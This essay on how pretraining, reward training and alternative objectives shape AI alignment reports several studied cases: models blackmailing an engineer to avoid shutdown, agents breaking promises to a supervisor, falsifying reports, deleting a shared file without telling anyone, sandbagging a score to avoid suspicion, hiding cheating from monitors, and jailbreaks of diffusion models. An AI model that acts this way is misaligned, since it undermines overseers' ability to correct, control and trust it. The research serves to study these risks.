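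The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is weaker. Random choice would select the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% show little preference either way. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which would pull its score towards 50%. Removing AI discussion may have helped partly because it produced a model less prone to choosing by position.

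Surprisingly, the model in the third row, which read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, ended up better than the ordinary one after post-training, making misaligned choices 21% of the time compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Maini and colleagues (2025), in work on building safety into pretraining data, had similarly found that some toxic text helps a model represent what it should avoid. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply early in the last stage of base training, while it was still reading misaligned documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues could not say why.

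Timing made a large difference. When the misaligned documents appeared only in the last tenth or so of base training, the base model chose badly on 67% of the article questions. When they appeared only in a final billion tokens, it did so on 74%. Both scores are well above chance and are the study's best evidence that training on text about misaligned AIs can make a model misaligned. After post-training, both models were still worse than the ordinary one, at 42% and 43%. Adding aligned documents only in the final billion tokens also worked, cutting the rate to 1% in the base model and 9% in the post-trained model. A developer could therefore improve an existing base model without training a new one.

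The content of the documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels to include a friendly AI, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion, but these stories worked much less well than documents about AIs facing the kind of decision in the test. The 9% may therefore be due in large part to how closely the documents matched the test. The added text made little difference on a general personality test, and it did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

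Choosing between two written options is also very different from taking actions. The models were too small to use tools or carry out a deception, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. The added text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Changing the character of a commercial assistant

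In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger models that could take actions. In earlier tests at Anthropic, some models placed in invented workplaces had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Safety training might have encouraged it by mistake, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

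The researchers favour the last explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the tests the model had to act on its own using tools. In that unfamiliar setting, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation, though it often behaved badly under its own name too.

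Three tests measured how often Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well lowered its rate of misbehaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

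Conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice were much more efficient. Three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens in which the assistant faced the dilemma itself, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that revision the rate was 19%.

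This fits the persona selection model fairly well. Many characters might decline to blackmail someone, including one who merely expects to be caught. Thoughtful advice about someone else's dilemma is better evidence of the adviser's values.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the base model's predictions about how AIs behave, by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Fiction helped here, though it had done little in Tice and colleagues' experiments. This may be because larger models generalize more broadly from a story, or because many of these stories narrated the character's reasons and feelings, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which ingredients matter.

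The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so the rewards pushed in the same direction as the documents. It is less clear whether a good character would survive rewards for finishing tasks by any means that work, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

There are also signs that models don't reliably apply what they learn in post-training to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, as if they had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it. Lindsey (2026) is more cautious in *Interpretability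 team priorities update* than in the persona selection post he co-wrote in February. He warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If post-training simply selected a coherent person, a lesson learned in one setting should carry over to others more reliably.

### How much is the data and how much the objective

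Tice and colleagues came close to changing one cause while holding the rest fixed. They kept the loss, architecture and post-training the same but changed about 1% of the training text, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The training text is a cause of this risk that developers can change without giving up next-token prediction.

The training objective turns descriptions of AIs into behaviour. The cross-entropy loss falls when a model correctly predicts what a fictional AI does next, whether the writer meant the AI as an example to follow or a warning. When a developer then asks the model to write as an AI, those predictions become actions. This does not depend on predicting one token at a time, because a system that learned to produce whole pages of the same text would also need to represent David's ambition and HAL's refusal to open the doors.

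Training with an objective that doesn't use human text, like the one that produced the chess and Go networks, would remove the villains, but also the decent characters and the ideas of honesty and kindness that post-training relies on. Predicting human text therefore supplies much of the material for both safe and unsafe assistants, and what developers do afterwards strongly influences which kind users get. In the insecure-code experiments, the pretrained model and the faulty code were the same in both conditions, and a change to the request determined the outcome.

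Training text now includes the writing of earlier assistants and reports of their misconduct, so a new model learns partly by predicting other AIs. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that adding examples of good AI behaviour to the training text is an easier remedy than keeping research on AI misbehaviour off the internet. Base models trained on text without AI discussion chose badly 31% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained on unfiltered text with good examples added. Doing both lowered the rate to 4%, but after post-training the advantage over adding examples alone was only two percentage points.

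## Pure predictors compared with systems trained for reward

A pretrained model can write lines for HAL 9000, but pretraining never rewards it for achieving HAL's goals. The training text already exists when training starts and the model's outputs can't change it, so the model can lower its cross-entropy loss only by predicting the next token better. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own output, so the model can raise its score by doing the task well or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

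The argument that prediction is the safer objective rests mainly on the contrast between pure predictors and systems trained for reward. It concerns predictors in the strict sense, so it applies much better to base models than to today's assistants.

### Why predicting fixed text might be safe

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The cameras stand for the whole process that turns events into training text, in which someone writes a page, a site publishes it and a developer's software collects it. To predict this text well, a system needs some model of the world that produced it.

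A network with low loss could be a loose collection of heuristics, a predictor of the world, or a deceptive agent that predicts well for its own reasons. Hubinger and colleagues judge, without proof, that a predictor is comparatively likely because predicting the next observation is such a simple objective. They call this the easiest "inner alignment" problem they know of, meaning the problem of getting a network to adopt the objective it was trained on rather than a stand-in for it.

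Their safe predictor must also be myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as good as possible without trying to make later ones easier. A non-myopic model might steer a story towards one endlessly repeated word, because repetition is easy to predict. Teacher forcing doesn't reward this steering, because the real next token always replaces whatever the model would have written.

People get useful work from a predictor by conditioning it, which means supplying some text and having it predict what follows. They could supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the report from a year later. To write it, the model has to infer what the researcher did in between. But a prompt supplies only observations, and the model infers what probably caused them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model reading that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about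 him, it may infer that he went home to his family, but if it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there was an earthquake.

Some reinforcement learning also resembles conditioning a predictor on evidence. In the Canberra model, a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplied the odds of "Canberra" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Under Bayes' rule, evidence 7.4 times as likely if the answer were Canberra as if it were not would have the same effect. A lightly rewarded model may therefore still behave like a predictor that has received some extra evidence. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as conditioning, though they are unsure whether this is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback. The comparison is weaker when the reward dominates. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same reward multiplies the odds by about 485 million, which overwhelms almost anything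 the model learned from text.

### When the likeliest author is a harmful AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a predictor may predict the output of another AI without users realising. Suppose someone asks for a scientific paper better than nearly anything people have written, and the model assigns equal probability to a future paper coming from a person or an AI. If one human paper in 10,000 reaches the requested standard, compared with one AI paper in 100, the odds are 100 to 1 that a paper of that standard was written by an AI. If a tenth of those AIs are secretly hostile, about a tenth of the papers the model produces will be predictions of what a hostile AI would write, including any flaws it would plant.

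This can happen even if the predictor has no hostile aim and isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we shouldn't trust a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

One proposed remedy is to choose prompts that make a trustworthy human author more likely, for instance by including evidence of where and when the text appeared. This gets harder as the request becomes more ambitious, because exceptional quality makes a human author less likely. Proponents therefore recommend the approach only for work at or slightly above human level. It has probably also become harder to apply since 2023, because training text now contains so much writing by AIs.

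### Forecasts that make themselves true

Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a capable predictor's forecasts could change the events they describe. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability $p$ of a petrol shortage, and people who hear a high figure rush to fill their tanks, so that the true chance of a shortage becomes $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The forecast is accurate only if $p = 0.5$, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

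The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better.

| Announced probability | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.46 |

An announcement of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.82 ln 0.9 + 0.18 ln 0.1, or −0.50. The honest announcement scores worse than a small exaggeration in either direction. The best announcements, about 0.96 and 0.04, score equally well, although one makes a shortage likely and the other makes it unlikely.

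Splitting the expected score into two parts shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is after the announcement, and the second term is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the true one. Announcing 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.22 nats because the event becomes more predictable, and loses only 0.03 nats because the announcement is inaccurate.

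A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule, there is a situation where the forecast affects the outcome and a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, an honest forecast that gives every outcome some chance almost never scores best.

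For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. They also prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. In their simulations with the common quadratic score, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. In the petrol example, the quadratic score is highest when the forecaster announces certainty, although the true chance is then 90%.

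The incentive depends on a loop in which the announcement changes the event and training then favours forecasters that scored well on the changed event. Pretraining has no such loop because the text is fixed. Since $q$ is constant, so is the entropy term, and the score can improve only if $p$ moves closer to $q$.

Training on events that earlier forecasts affected doesn't necessarily create the incentive either. Suppose a developer's first model gives an event a probability of 0.9, and the developer trains the next model on a record of what happened, treating that record as fixed. The second model forecasts 0.82, the third 0.756, and later ones approach 0.5. No model gains from influencing the event, because each is trained only to match the record it receives. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and several related methods, including prediction markets, produce honest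 or nearly honest forecasts. A developer who deploys many models and keeps the one with the best live score would create the incentive, because a model that forecasts 0.96 would outscore the honest one. Using the live score as a reward in reinforcement learning would also create it.

Honesty also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In another example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because each matches the probability of a run once the newspaper prints it. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above 60%. Both forecasts are accurate and earn the same expected score, so neither accuracy nor the score favors the one that makes a run less likely.

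### What reward training changes

In reinforcement learning, the score always depends on what the model does. A coding agent that earns a reward when all tests pass might fix the program or edit the tests. Pretraining has no close equivalent to this kind of reward hacking because the model has no tests to edit.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from a broader tendency it calls reward-seeking. A model may learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without representing the grader (the process that scores its work). A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, the model disregarded a user's request for an odd number when accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.

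Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. For the same reason, more training may not remove it. Safety tests also become less informative, since a model that expects a reward for behaving safely will behave safely during the test.

To test whether a model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users', Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a compact way of building lists in Python and users favoured loops. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader favours, the model is putting the grader's preferences first. The documents never described how an AI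 behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Ordinary next-token prediction was enough to implant the beliefs.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints were probably not just better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a test involving a promise,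 but mixed on two other main tests.

In the promise test, an agent had to promise its supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
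|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A test in which the agent could falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern. All the checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. Pretraining presumably taught the model what graders are, and further reward training made its beliefs about them affect its behaviour more.

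The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's reward training may have been too brief or too narrow to produce it, and a small project on a single model family can't settle the question.

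*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose that training reinforces successful behaviour 10,000 times, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task gets at most 100 reinforcements, whereas a habit of working out what the grader checks could get all 10,000. In the toy model, enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. Van der Weij and colleagues say that discussion of how such traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Their December framework for Apollo Research is meant to supply measurements for comparing and testing those arguments.

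Developers now train models on many different tasks. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of environments at about a million.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates differ greatly between models that all began as next-token predictors. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

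| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Reward training alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The choice of tasks, the quality of the graders and the safety training probably all matter, though these figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

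A low score is good evidence of how a model behaves in the test's scenarios, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in other work. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning the answers in training but not from recognising that they are in a test. Højmark and colleagues saw models side with a user over a grader because they concluded that the conflict between the two was a trap. They also cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

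Punishing the cheating that developers detect can make the rest harder to find. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that lowering the reward for detected cheating also trains a model towards cheating that the monitor misses. If, for example, a monitor catches 90% of obvious cheats and 20% of subtle ones, and caught cheats get no reward, then obvious cheats get 10% of the full reward on average and subtle ones get 80%. Hu and colleagues let training on detected cheats change only a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters. In small models, this also removed some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

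*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four controlled environments that a model can keep or even improve its score while a hidden shortcut becomes more common, so ordinary performance scores may not be enough to detect the shortcut. Learning to cheat may also make a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a grader influenced the choice between loops and compact lists, in ordinary models and in versions that had learned reward hacking. The grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

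### A predictor that separates claims from facts

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, wants to keep prediction and drop both reward training and the imitation of human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists with research or act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

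Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal version in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that an ordinary language model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating people, and that rewarding it for winning approval adds further unwanted aims. The predictor they propose would learn from human text without imitating it.

A program first labels every item of training data as either a fact or a claim. Measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts. The program records nearly everything else as something that someone said. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not record the acceleration itself as a fact. The predictor then looks for explanations of why people made these claims, and must always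 consider the possibility that a claim is true.

This changes the answer in the Canberra example. An ordinary predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 30% because 30% of the texts name Sydney. Now suppose that writers choose only between these two cities, name the right one 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, and that a second system uses these facts to infer which city is right. It starts with equal probabilities for the two cities. After seven texts that name Canberra and three that name Sydney, its odds in favour of Canberra are $(7/3)^{7-3}$, or about 30 to 1. After 100 texts in the same proportions, they are more than 500 trillion to 1. The same 100 texts would only give the ordinary predictor a more reliable estimate that 30% of writers name Sydney.

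The result depends on judging the writers correctly. If most of them had copied the same mistake, a system that treated them as independent, reliable sources would be just as certain of the wrong city. The proposed predictor would have to learn how reliable sources are, partly by comparing their claims with measurements and proofs. Bengio and colleagues assume it could apply what it learns to subjects where such checks are rare, but say this needs testing.

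Formally, the target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities you get by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, usually favouring simpler ones, and updating on all the data. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers couldn't reward answers for their results, or even choose between versions by their accuracy after release. This rules out the kind of selection that rewarded dishonest forecasts of a petrol shortage. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, as in the bank example, separate software would choose between them by rules that people can inspect.

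### What the safety argument proves

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when their weights are random, before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, whatever the final loss.

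The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses 20 separate warnings, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of missing each. If the errors are independent, only one predictor in $10^{20}$ would miss them all.

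However, errors in a neural network often aren't independent. One internal feature, like the one Wang and colleagues found behind GPT-4o's misbehaviour, could lower the estimated harm of a whole class of actions and cause all 20 misses together. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental connections between useful features and dangerous ones, and include their effect during training in $C_{\text{bad}}$. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never directly rewards harmful results. This is reasonable, but they have not measured it in a trained system.

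Consequence-invariance also has a gap. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects which way it moves. The formal condition prevents the predictor from steering the number towards 5 from both sides, because the situation is symmetrical and the predictor would have to treat −5 the same way. But the predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

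The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so it does not protect against dangers that the data don't reveal. It also does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile inputs or groups of interacting predictors. People must still specify which harm to prevent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that writing a definition that withstands determined attempts to exploit it might amount to solving the whole alignment problem.

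### Objections and what remains to be built

A long-standing objection to predictors is that an accurate forecast can leave out information the predictor has. Hubinger and colleagues recount an example by Paul Christiano and others, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault. A predictor of the camera's images gives the same forecast whether the diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will take it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. If another program chooses an action by how good the predicted images look, it may choose one that puts a false image in front of the camera.

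Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by letting people ask whether the diamond is in the vault as well as what the camera will show. It would also state the hypotheses behind its answer in ordinary language, and training would penalise explanations that didn't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain information that it can't express in words.

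Another objection is that a sufficiently capable predictor might seek power to predict better. Bengio and colleagues reply that training rewards only accuracy on a fixed set of data, so changing the world can't increase the reward. Ordinary pretraining has the same advantage. Using fixed data removes a reason for training to produce such an aim but doesn't rule out the aim arising by accident, so the argument also requires dangerous predictors to be rare.

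Much of the system is still a specification. The July paper lists what the labelling program must do but gives no finished algorithm. The predictor would not start from an existing language model, so its developers couldn't build directly on the pretraining behind today's assistants. Bengio and colleagues do, however, suggest fine-tuning an existing model on labelled data as an early test of the idea.

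*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that the system would be accurate enough to compete with reward-trained models. The announcement proposes experiments but reports no results from a trained system. LawZero is now working on versions that can act as agents, but the safety argument doesn't cover them.

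## Other training objectives and other orders of writing

Scientist AI would change the data, the objective and the way people use the system, so a safe version would be weak evidence about next-token prediction in particular. Other designs change less. Some train on the same text with a different objective, and others generate words in a different order.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is the smallest change to next-token prediction. The network gets extra outputs, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead while the ordinary head predicts the next one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) adds the extra heads' cross-entropy losses to the usual loss.

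The extra heads can change what a model learns, as they did in the path puzzle. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) suggests that this happens because they give more weight to the few tokens that determine how the text continues. Most tokens follow easily from their neighbours, but several of the heads' predictions depend on each of these few. When a model predicts $n$ tokens at a time, such a token gets a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ in the loss, and an inconsequential token gets $n$. With four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4, whereas ordinary training gives both a weight of 1.

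The target stays the same, however. Each head has its lowest loss when its probabilities match the text, so a model trained on the Canberra example would still give Sydney 30% and still have to guess a birthday it had never seen. *KORMo* (2025) trained small models both ways under identical conditions and compared them on nine measures, two from TruthfulQA. Next-token prediction scored slightly higher on average, but multi-token prediction did better on some tasks that need reasoning or factual recall. *LightMTP* (2026) warns that predicting the extra tokens can interfere with predicting the next one.

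Writing several tokens at once adds the risk that the tokens won't fit together. Under the definition in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), the heads choose their tokens independently, given the text so far. If "She flew to" continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, two independent heads would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Developers can have the ordinary next-token head check the proposed tokens, and *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) counts compatibility with this check as a feature of the method. Users then see text that follows the ordinary next-token predictions, including their errors.

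### Training on a judge's verdict

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) changes the training target through a method called self-improving pretraining. The method cuts web documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, the program gathers possible continuations of all the text before it: the original chunk, a stronger model's rewrite of that chunk, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. An already trained assistant model scores the continuations for safety and quality. Training then makes the best one more likely and, in one version, the worst one less likely.

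The text before the chunk stays unchanged, even if it is abusive, so the model practises recovering from a bad beginning. This is close to a loss that checks each answer against an atlas, but with another language model in place of the atlas.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, using web text filtered to include a lot of unsafe material. The safety score below is a weighted average over five sets of tests. The last column shows how often another model rated the continuation of an unsafe opening above the original Llama model's continuation, so 50% means equal quality.

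| Starting point | Training | Safety score | Preferred on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Next-token, original text | 75.5 | 52.6% |
| Existing model | Next-token, rewritten text | 86.5 | 50.6% |
| Existing model | Judge, with 16 attempts | 91.1 | 77.7% |
| Random weights | Next-token, original text | 85.2 | 2.4% |
| Random weights | Next-token, rewritten text | 96.7 | 2.4% |
| Random weights | Judge, with one attempt | 97.5 | 12.1% |

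The second and fifth rows are the most informative because they keep next-token prediction and change only the text. In the existing model, rewriting the text produced 11.0 of the 15.6 points that separate the judge's method from ordinary training. In the model trained from scratch, it produced 11.5 of the 12.3 points. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the data, and the judge mainly improved the writing. However, an assistant wrote the new text, so the text carries the effects of that assistant's earlier post-training.

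The safety score can also be high for incoherent output. Tan and colleagues trained one model on single attempts of its own, without a judge, and it ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. It scored 99.5 on safety, the highest in the study. Incoherence may also explain why the weak model in the fourth row scored higher than the original Llama model, which got 76.9. The improvement was uneven too. On one set of harmful requests, the judge-trained version of the existing model was safe only 49% of the time, compared with 35% after ordinary training.

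A separate experiment rewarded factual accuracy. The judge compared each attempt with the original text and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on whether it contained a hallucination. The average factuality score reached 57.6, compared with 44.0 after further next-token training. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the rewards and graded most of the tests, which could inflate the result. But accuracy also rose from 21.5% to 27.7% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. Replacing the objective can apparently reduce false statements, as one would expect from the theory of Kalai and colleagues. Rewarding safety did not improve factuality, nor did rewarding factuality improve safety, so developers have to reward each quality they want.

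The method is slower than ordinary pretraining, especially when the model makes many attempts per chunk. It also adds a grader to pretraining, which allows reward hacking, something that is impossible when the model only predicts fixed text.

### Filling in the blanks

A diffusion language model writes in a different order from a next-token model. In training, a program hides some of the tokens in a real text and the network predicts them. The loss again depends on the probability the network gave to the correct tokens. To write, the program starts with a reply that is all blanks and fills them in over several passes.

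Suppose a user asks where Canberra is, and the reply has four blanks. In the first pass, the network proposes a token for every blank at once: "It" with 60% confidence, "is" with 90%, "in" with 80% and "Australia" with 70%. The program keeps the two most confident proposals and blanks out the others, leaving "___ is in ___". In the second pass, the network receives the kept words as input, and its confidence in "It" and "Australia" rises to 95%. The program keeps both, which completes the reply. Each proposal can depend on words to its right as well as its left. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping the most confident tokens as the standard rule.

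Diffusion language models are now commercial products. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, which writes over 1,000 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two small models built for speed. Some diffusion models are made from next-token predictors. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) explains that Google made DiffusionGemma by training Gemma 4 further, using less than 10% of the original number of training tokens. The model refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel but can still write from left to right with little loss of quality.

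*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) used such a conversion to compare hallucination rates. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two models should have much the same factual knowledge. The other pair, LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B, have similar architectures and sizes but were trained separately. All four are base models, which partly explains the very high rates.

| Model | Way of writing | Wrong, of questions attempted | Accepted something nonexistent as real |
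|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |

Diffusion did worse on both measures in both pairs. It doesn't prevent hallucination, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to, since the network still learns to match its training text. The size of the gap is less certain. Converting Qwen into Dream changed its weights and may have damaged some of its knowledge, and Guo and Tan had the models fill 1,024 blanks at once, more than their training had prepared them for.

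Errors can also persist in a diffusion model. In the standard procedure, the model never revises a token it has kept, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Extra passes helped Dream, which fills in blanks in a varied order, but not LLaDA, which in practice writes mostly from left to right. Dream's varied order also introduced a problem. When it put a stray number or programming keyword in a later blank, it sometimes changed the subject to fit that word. Annotators found such changes of subject in 58% of the failed Dream outputs they examined and 38% of LLaDA's. Researchers have since proposed ways to correct individual tokens, but Guo and Tan have not yet tested them.

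### Resistance to misuse and its limits

Several attacks that get harmful answers out of left-to-right models work less well on diffusion models. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, propose that even if an early pass suggests a token that agrees to a harmful request, later passes can replace it with a refusal before the program keeps it.

He and colleagues assume that each pass multiplies the probability of an unsafe reply by at most some factor below 1. If an attack leaves that probability at 90% and the factor is 0.9, 32 passes reduce it to about 3%. With a factor of 0.99, it would still be about 65%. They support the assumption by sampling replies at each pass and checking for refusal phrases, which became more common in later passes.

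The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. One attack succeeded 16% of the time on the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B in another study. Differences in the two models' training could account for the gap. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 write strictly from left to right in this test, so the order of writing can't explain the gap, although the model's repeated passes might.

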